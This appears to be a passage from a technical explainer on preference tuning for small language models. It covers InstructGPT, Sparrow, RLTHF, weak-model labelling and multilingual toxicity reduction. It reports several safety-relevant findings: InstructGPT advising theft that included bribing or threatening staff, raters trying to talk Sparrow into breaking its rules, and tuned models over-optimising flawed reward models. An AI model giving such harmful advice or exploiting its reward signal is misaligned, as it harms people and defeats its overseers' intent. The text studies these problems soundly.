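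Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Labellers had written the prompts used to train that earlier version, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Requests to write something, such as a story or an advert, made up 46% of customers' prompts, open questions 12% and brainstorming 11%. Only 4% asked for a summary. More than 96% of the data was in English. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user and kept prompts from users in the test set out of the training set.

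| Training step | Prompts | From labellers | From customers | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference pairs. Four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. But the same answer appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in one pass through the data and overfitted, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

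All three sizes of InstructGPT were trained against reward models with 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more compute to run. The reward model for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was therefore more than four times its size. In the summarising experiments, the smaller reward model had made more odd errors than the larger one. Some of the small InstructGPT's success may therefore come from the size of its reward model, but Ouyang and colleagues used no other size, so the effect can't be measured from their results.

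During the model's training, labellers were told to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they were told to put truth and harmlessness first for most tasks.

### What the labellers preferred

In the main test, labellers compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The team tested untuned GPT-3 both with and without a prefix, a passage of examples placed before the prompt to get the model to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one with the highest score from the reward model.

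The prefix helped GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and reinforcement learning helped most. At the largest size, InstructGPT had these win rates:

| Opponent (all with 175 billion parameters) | Win rate of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning (the baseline) | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
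| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 |

FLAN and T0 are large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, but the resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the baseline, which was trained on about 13,000. Academic collections tend to contain tasks whose answers a program can check, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. Training on prompts similar to the test prompts evidently helped a great deal, and InstructGPT had that advantage in the main test.

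Ouyang and colleagues present the smaller models' win rates in a chart, without exact values. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had a higher win rate against the baseline than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. But its win rate was below 50%, so labellers more often chose the baseline, a large model trained only to imitate example answers. They also rated the larger versions of InstructGPT above the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

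The chart compares every model with the baseline, so it does not show how often the small model would beat GPT-3 in a direct comparison. The Bradley-Terry formula can estimate that rate, but here it exaggerates. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the baseline and the baseline's 70.2% against the FLAN model imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the measured figure was 78%. The chart is therefore poor evidence for the margins between the models, although it is good evidence for their order.

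Popular accounts often give a margin anyway. One online summary, *InstructGPT*, mistakenly attributes an 85% win rate over GPT-3 to the 1.3-billion-parameter model and concludes that alignment matters far more than size. That win rate is for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3.

The researchers acknowledged that prompts written for an earlier InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of which were passages for the model to continue, and the results did not change significantly. The preference for InstructGPT is therefore less likely to be an effect of how customers phrased their requests. However, the test still measures only the preferences of people following OpenAI's instructions.

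On tests with known answers, the large untuned model is far ahead. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short scene, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was right 56% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 79%, with sample questions in the prompt. The gap can be wider in editing. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT of about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 38.5%. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 35.6%, so tuning did not help the largest model either.

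*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expresses an improvement as the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect. For InstructGPT, it estimates a factor of more than 3,900, the product of at least 30 for supervised fine-tuning and at least 130 for RLHF. The factor is this large because it is based on labellers' preferences. On standard language benchmarks, the same analysis found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, so a factor based on those would be close to 1.

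### What the small model's total leaves out

Ouyang and colleagues give compute figures for the largest model in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Stage, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

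OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post announcing the models, suggests thinking of tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. OpenAI reasoned that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and so had little capacity to teach anything new. This view fits the formula for $\pi^*$, but the argument from compute is loose, because a few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model a specific fact or format with almost no compute.

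Counting only the 1.3-billion-parameter model's own training leaves out most of the computation used to produce it. PPO also used two networks of 6 billion parameters each, the reward model and a value function, which predicts how much reward a partly written answer will earn. Both descended from a GPT-3 model of about that size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.20 × 10²² operations for pretraining the version closest in size, which has 6.7 billion parameters. That is about five times as many as for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

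The value function and the reward model also account for most of the computation in the reinforcement learning. The small model needs about 13 billion operations for each token written, at roughly 10 per parameter. Training the value function and running the reward model on every answer together take around 60 billion operations per token. These rough estimates ignore the added pretraining text.

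Even so, pretraining the small model and the 6.7-billion-parameter model together took 1.44 × 10²² operations, less than 5% of the total for the largest GPT-3. This was six times what pretraining the small model alone took. Users get the full saving in compute, because they run only the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

None of these totals includes the labellers' time. For the reward model's training set alone, they assessed between 130,000 and 300,000 answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a list of questions about it, then ranked the answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but they state in the checklist attached to the published version that they did not report hourly wages or the total paid. Tuning a smaller model does not make this labour cheaper, although one set of judgements can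 be used to tune models of several sizes, as it was here.

### Obedience, truth and harm

According to the labellers, InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. These results pool all three model sizes, so they do not show how much the smallest model gained.

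The next table shows results from automatic tests for each model size. The truthfulness rows come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which are easy to answer with a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. The toxicity rows give average scores from a program that rates how rude or abusive a text is. The bias rows measure how strongly a model favours one of two sentences that differ in a detail such as a mechanic's gender. A score of 1 means no preference, and lower scores mean a stronger preference.

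| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 31% | 30% | 28% | 71% |
| True and informative answers | 19% | 29% | 25% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be biased and offensive | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.285 | 0.400 |
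| Gender bias (Winogender), no instruction | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Gender bias, told to be respectful | 0.774 | 0.608 | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| Wider social bias (CrowS-Pairs), no instruction | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| Wider social bias, told to be respectful | 0.419 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.243 |

On this test, the large model became much more truthful, but the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which people had preferred to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did not clearly improve. Its share of true answers hardly changed. More of its answers were both true and informative, but the automatic scoring overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human raters found that every tuned model improved except this one, which they rated slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

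Tuning reduced toxicity when the prompt asked for respect, but made almost no difference without that instruction. With it, Ouyang and colleagues report about 25% fewer toxic outputs, and the average toxicity scores in the table fell by about 15% at both sizes. The tuned models also followed instructions to be offensive more closely, mainly at 6 billion parameters, where the score was 0.512 after tuning, against 0.261 for GPT-3. At 1.3 billion, the score hardly changed. On OpenAI's customer prompts, tuning did not significantly reduce sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, all of which were already rare.

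Tuning did not improve scores on either bias test. When prompted to be respectful, the tuned models became more certain of their choices, which counts as more bias on these tests. A weakness of this measure is that a model that always chose the less stereotyped sentence would score as badly as one that always chose the more stereotyped sentence. The researchers found no clear pattern in the sentences the models preferred.

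The paper gives examples of the 175-billion-parameter model accepting false premises, but it gives no error rates and no examples from smaller models. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that the training set had too few prompts with false premises. The model also hedged on simple questions. The researchers had asked labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and they thought the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging in general.

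Training a model to follow instructions can also lead it to follow harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the untuned GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT gave advice that included bribing or threatening an employee. InstructGPT's training had rewarded helpfulness above harmlessness, so it was responding as it had been trained to. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps their tendency to follow instructions even when doing so could lead to real harm.

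### New judges, languages and tasks

OpenAI hired a second group of labellers, who had contributed no training data, to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the original 40. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group at all three model sizes. The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups and trained 6-billion-parameter reward models, each on the choices of four groups. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

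This is good evidence that the correction did not depend on particular individuals. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because OpenAI's labellers were mostly English speakers and the second group came from the same two companies as the first, though its members did not take the screening test. Even within the training group, any two labellers made the same choice only about 73% of the time.

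There is less evidence on other languages and code, and it concerns only the tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The researchers picked prompts to illustrate what the model could do and did not measure how often it succeeded. It wrote a story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, while GPT-3 responded with more writing prompts. When the same request was in Swedish, the tuned model answered mostly in English. It gave a sensible but slightly wrong explanation when asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 replied to that question with multiple-choice options, though it could answer it about half the time. The tuned model therefore followed instructions on material that was rare in the feedback, but it had a great deal of knowledge of French and code to draw on, and these examples don't show that a 1.3-billion-parameter model would generalize as far.

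### Mixing pretraining text into the updates

The first InstructGPT models trained with PPO lost ground on several standard benchmarks, an example of an alignment tax. To limit the loss, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective, so that training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\!\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

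The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and the term rises when the model gives that passage a higher probability. $\gamma$, which was 27.8 for every model size, sets the weight of this term. In each step the researchers computed one update from the rewarded answers and another from the pretraining passages, then applied them together. They used eight passages for every answer, which doubled the training time. The models trained this way are called InstructGPT.

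The results below are for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with sample questions in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| Reading that requires reasoning (DROP) | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 36.0 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
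| Continuing a scene (HellaSwag) | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.9 |

The added pretraining text recovered nearly all the loss in reading comprehension and about 60% of the loss in translation. It helped less when the prompt had no sample questions. SQuADv2 scores then fell from 52.0 to 45.4 after RLHF alone and to 45.5 with the added text.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. When the researchers raised $\beta$ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 2, which is 100 times its normal value of 0.02, the benchmark losses remained and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to its starting point there and still change elsewhere. Pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text. Some KL penalty was still necessary. Even with the pretraining text, labellers gave poor ratings when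 $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Mixing also made training more stable and less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. Without it, every run on the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, meaning that training broke down. Mixing hardly changed labellers' overall preferences.

Mixing in pretraining text did make the smallest model less truthful. On the automatic TruthfulQA test, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers to 55% of the questions with RLHF alone but only 30% with the pretraining text, which is about where GPT-3 had started. The 175-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 71%. Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing might bring back undesirable behaviour from the pretraining data, and text from the internet contains many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about. They did not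 explain why the small model's score fell so much more.

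## Putting a few human judgements where they matter most

Human labelling costs as much for a small model as for a large one, so a team with little money needs to know how few judgements would be enough if people judged only the cases where their answers make a difference.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind used an early form of this to train Sparrow, a large chatbot (70 billion parameters) that can search the web. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a reward model that estimated the chance that a conversation broke a given rule, and they trained Sparrow on its score combined with that of an ordinary preference model.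 Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. People liked the answers of a version trained on preferences alone better than the untuned model's, but that version broke the rules more often.

Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Web searches also turned up convincing support for bad medical answers.

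With Sparrow, people decided in advance what to check. More recent methods leave that choice to a model.

### Correcting a machine's labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let GPT-4o label every preference pair and then looked for the labels most likely to be wrong. To find them, they trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on GPT-4o's labels and had it score the same pairs. For each pair they computed

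$$\Delta = \hat r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and "chosen" means chosen by GPT-4o. A large positive $\Delta$ means that the reward model agrees with the label. A negative one means that it disagrees, even though it was trained on that very label. This can happen because the reward model picks up the features that explain most of the labels, and a label that goes against them stays badly fitted. The method therefore depends on GPT-4o being right about most of the easy pairs.

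The cycle runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the reward model trains on the labels.
2. A program sorts the pairs by $\Delta$. It finds the value above which the labels look safe, and reverses every label whose $\Delta$ is below the negative of that value. If pairs above 3 count as safe, it reverses those below −3 without asking anyone.
3. People label the pairs just above that lower cut-off, 4% of the data in each round.
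4. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, each repeated four times so that the machine's labels don't swamp them, and on the pairs near the top of the ranking. The program leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.
5. The new reward model scores all the pairs again, and the next round begins.

Xu and colleagues used two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs of chatbot answers, compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other, a version of OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons, has 93,000. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, so each round used human labels for 1% of the full dataset. With human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs (about 9,700), the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. With labels for 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500), accuracy rose from 78.8% to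 88.0%. The researchers then used the reward model to relabel the full dataset, and used the result to tune Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO.

The table gives the tuned model's win rate against the same model after supervised fine-tuning only, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge on 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
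| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Full human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| The original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF slightly outperformed full human labelling on both tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of doubtful pairs, which left cleaner labels. The lead is only about twice the sampling error, which does not account for variation between training runs.

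The last two rows differ because the experiment used existing public labels instead of new annotators. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the chatbot pairs and 20% of the summaries. They treated the altered labels as the truth in all their experiments. They argued that the public labels contain many mistakes, and DPO did work better on the altered set.

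This weakens the headline figure a good deal. Each "human" label in the 6% had already passed through a reward model trained on all 161,000, which a team starting from scratch wouldn't have. The altered labels are also, by construction, ones that a reward model can learn, so 90% accuracy is easier to reach on them than on people's raw choices. Xu and colleagues note that errors in the human labels get mixed up with the hard pairs their method sends to people, and so spread into later rounds. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that annotators with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes.

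### Refreshing the judge during training

RLTHF finishes its labelling before the small model is tuned. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Ye and Benton kept asking for expert judgements during tuning, because a reward model that starts out accurate becomes less accurate as the tuned model's answers change.

Their experiment follows Cotra's sandwiching idea, with a stronger model in place of the human expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert, writing a detailed critique of a story and scoring it out of 100. Qwen3-8B also served as the proxy, the cheap judge whose scores drive the training. Training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them, raised the average by 39 points. Ye and Benton measured every cheaper method as a share of that gain:

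$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{method}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{direct}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

where $s$ is the expert's average score for the stories. With no help from the expert, training on the proxy's scores recovered 8% of the gap, or about 3 points. Over-optimisation then set in within a few hundred steps.

In the first method, the expert critiqued a batch of stories, and a strong model turned ten of the critiques into a marking guide for the proxy's prompt. Qwen3-8B trained against the proxy for 50 steps, and the expert then scored 100 new stories. Training continued unless the score had clearly fallen, in which case it stopped, the expert wrote new critiques, and the proxy got a new guide. The checks were frequent because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse. This method recovered up to 35% of the gap, about 14 points, with around 3,000 expert judgements. The first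 guide produced nearly all of that gain. Most of the judgements were used to check for over-optimisation and to choose between candidate guides.

The second method changed the proxy's parameters by fine-tuning it on the expert's critiques. These proxies held up better under training, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of several hundred steps instead of waiting for the score to fall. They also tried both methods on Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The task was to plan a first experiment for a research proposal in AI safety.

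| Model and method | Gap recovered | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, marking guide | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy, less data | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned proxy, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, marking guide | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned proxy | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For Haiku 4.5 the marking guide was no use, since the unaided proxy had already recovered 39%.

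The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the scores alone, with as much data as in the largest run, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps after every update. A proxy that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. If the same holds for human experts, they could write comments and skip the scores, which people find hard to assign consistently.

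The savings are relative to a procedure that nobody would carry out with people. Even the smallest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. If a person took 15 minutes to read a story and write a detailed critique, the first batch alone would take 750 hours. The expert model used for teaching also produced the final scores, and its instructions included a dislike of clichés and philosophical musing. Recovering 100% of the gap therefore means meeting Opus 4.1's standards under those instructions, and doesn't show whether human readers would like the stories. Each method had only one or two runs.

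### A labeller with 125 million parameters

GPT-4o and Claude Opus are expensive judges, though cheaper than people. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used a much smaller judge, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They took 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and trained OPT-125M with DPO on the human labels for half of them. OPT-125M then labelled the other half, choosing the answer in each pair with the larger gain $g(y)$, the quantity in the DPO loss. Tao and Li trained larger models on these labels, and identical models on the human labels for the same pairs.

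Tao and Li measured success by using a "gold" reward model to score each tuned model's answers to the test prompts. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and ranked near the top of a public leaderboard.

| Model tuned | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |
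| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about 2.2, so both kinds of label helped a great deal. The difference between them is less certain. When Tao and Li split the data in five other ways, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.81 with machine labels and 4.67 with human ones, but the variances they report, 0.12 and 0.14, are too large for that gap to mean much. They also had GPT-4 compare the two versions' answers to 100 prompts, and it chose each version about half the time. The results are best read as a draw, though 100 prompts are too few to rule out a real difference of several points.

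In the main experiment, OPT-125M learned from 50,000 human labels, far more than RLTHF used. A variant with about 6,250 human labels is more relevant to a small budget. In that variant, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 4.31 with machine labels and 4.37 with human ones.

OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. To find out why such poor agreement did no harm, Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model only on the pairs where the two labels differed. The score still rose by 1.79 over the untuned model. When they instead reversed the human labels on randomly chosen pairs, the score fell by 0.69. So OPT-125M's disagreements were less harmful than random errors. They occurred mostly on pairs whose two answers had similar scores from the gold model, where a wrong label does little harm.

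Tao and Li go further and conclude that the small model's choice was sometimes better than the person's, because the gold model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements. But the two models may share a preference that people don't have. One of Tao and Li's examples is a question about why weight affects a person's tolerance to alcohol. The answer OPT-125M chose begins "Studies suggest" and claims that heavier people may have a lower tolerance, which is generally the wrong way round. The answer the person chose claims that the body stores alcohol as fat, which is also false. The gold model gave OPT-125M's choice 8.05 and the person's 6.66.

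Matching human labels on this measure therefore shows only that a third model rates the two sets of answers equally well, not that the model being evaluated behaves correctly. The measure doesn't test truth separately, and it counts harmlessness only as part of a general preference.

The choice of gold model matters too. For Reddit summaries, where machine labels also came out ahead, Tao and Li used a DeBERTa-based reward model with about 400 million parameters because it led the leaderboard for that dataset. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports that the same model is right only 64.9% of the time on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. On mathematics and programming it gets 38.5%, which is worse than guessing.

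Pan shows that a judge of that size can do much better. She trained separate 400-million-parameter models for conversation, reasoning and safety, and together they averaged 86.4%, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The small models matched the large one on reasoning (91.2% against 90.6%) but were well behind on conversation (78.8% against 89.7%), the kind of judgement most human feedback concerns. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on everything averaged only 75.6%. The comparison favours the small models because they were given both answers together, whereas reward models on RewardBench normally score each answer separately.

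### Can a model tell where people are needed?

RLTHF rests on the assumption that a model can identify the examples that need a person. As evidence, Xu and colleagues report that it beat randomly chosen human labels by 5.6 points on chatbot answers and 2.5 on summaries. But they describe the random version as a plain mixture of GPT-4o's labels and human ones, with no mention of repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful pairs. Most of the method's gain seems to depend on those two steps. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method reached 87.7% accuracy on the chatbot pairs, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 75.8% with targeted human labels but neither step. A fair test of the targeting would also apply both steps to random labels, and the paper doesn't include one.

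Ye and Benton compared ways of choosing stories within their marking-guide method. They tried picking the stories on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither produced a better proxy than picking at random. Two guides written from the same stories differed more than the selection methods did. Picking by disagreement also would not reduce the expert's work, because the expert has to score every candidate story before the disagreements can be found.

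A larger test had a similar result. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with a form of DPO in which the model keeps writing new answers and a judge keeps labelling them. One version sent the judge random pairs of answers. The other picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. The second version had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already so varied that it can learn most of what there is to learn from a random sample alone.

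Their selection did help in one respect. When they tuned Gemma-2B for harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, it prevented the severe loss of accuracy that random selection sometimes caused. With random selection, accuracy on standard tests fell by 10 to 12 points on average, and the drop varied greatly between runs. Win rates were a poor guide to such damage. With a judge built on DeBERTa, they often passed 90% while accuracy on the tests fell by more than 10 points.

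This is weaker evidence against RLTHF than it first appears. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, using model judges throughout. The rule was meant to find the pairs that would teach the model most, whereas RLTHF is meant to find existing labels that are wrong, which may be easier. Selection can also help when the goal is an accurate reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) introduced a selection method that consistently beat the alternatives on HH-RLHF. One alternative, requesting labels for the pairs the model is least certain about, caught up later but lagged at first, probably because a model trained on few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. Anyone with a small budget may therefore run out of labels before that method starts to work.

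### Errors that both models miss

GPT-4o mislabelled about a quarter of the chatbot pairs by Xu and colleagues' standard, and people labelled only 6% of the pairs. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the reward model applying what it learned from those corrections to pairs that nobody had checked. This works for errors that resemble the corrected ones, but not for kinds of error that no person ever sees.

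Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers the longer answer, even when the extra length is padding. The reward model learns the same preference from GPT-4o's labels. When GPT-4o wrongly picks a padded answer, the reward model also scores that answer much higher, so $\Delta$ is large and the pair goes into the next round as a trusted example. When GPT-4o rightly picks a short answer, $\Delta$ is negative, and if it is negative enough, the program reverses the correct label. People would still label some of the pairs where GPT-4o picked the short answer and $\Delta$ is just above the cut-off, and those labels might weaken the preference for length. If GPT-4o always picked the longer answer, there would be no such pairs for people to label.

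This kind of bias is realistic. OpenAI's smaller reward model for summaries tended to give higher scores to summaries containing needless requests for advice, and a labelling model with the same bias would have hidden the problem.

RLTHF does include one check on the trusted pairs. People look at a sample of them, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure that GPT-4o has broadly understood the task. For the chatbot dataset, that is at most about 160 pairs. If one trusted label in 200 had the same fault, a check of that size would have a 45% chance of missing it, and finding a single example would hardly reveal a pattern. At the end of the process, a reward model that is 89.6% accurate would still mislabel about 17,000 of the 161,000 pairs, which is more than people labelled in total.

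The simplest safeguard is to have people judge some pairs chosen at random from the whole dataset, including pairs on which the models agree. A sample of 300 pairs would use about 3% of the 9,700 labels and have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the data. The person still has to notice the fault, and people miss some of the same things that models do. Random checks also can't repair a pair like the one about alcohol, where both answers are false and somebody would have to write a true one.

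## Toxicity training in English that carried over to 17 languages

Toxic language, such as insults, slurs and obscenity, is a promising target for preference tuning because a model that writes abuse can usually write something harmless instead. A small model that answers a question falsely, by contrast, may be unable to produce a true answer. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to reduce toxicity in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. All the training pairs were in English, yet the model also became less toxic in languages as different as Spanish, Korean and Arabic.

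The 24,576 pairs came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an earlier study of GPT-2 medium (about 355 million parameters) by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They gave GPT-2 sentences from Wikipedia and used its ordinary continuations as the preferred answers. For the rejected answers, they used a toxicity detector to steer GPT-2 into writing something toxic. Nobody compared the two continuations by hand. The experiment therefore tests how preference tuning works with clear, consistent preferences, and we can learn little from it about tuning on the hurried or conflicting judgements of real people.

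### Results in six models

Li and colleagues tested the models on about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text in 17 languages. Some were professional translations from English, and others were written to provoke toxicity specific to one culture. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

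After tuning, the chance that mGPT would write at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages and five training runs. Even before tuning, any single continuation was much less likely to be toxic than the 46.8% figure might suggest. The average toxicity score was 0.121, so at most about 24% of continuations can have reached 0.5, and at least three-quarters were already acceptable. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that this sort of correction is easy, because feedback only has to make the model do more often what it already does most of the time.

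The other models improved too:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters trained | Toxic at least once in 25, before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
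| Llama 3 | 8 billion | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

The smaller models improved most, but size may not be the reason. To save memory, Li and colleagues trained the larger models with QLoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM once with QLoRA and once with full training, the QLoRA version was more toxic.

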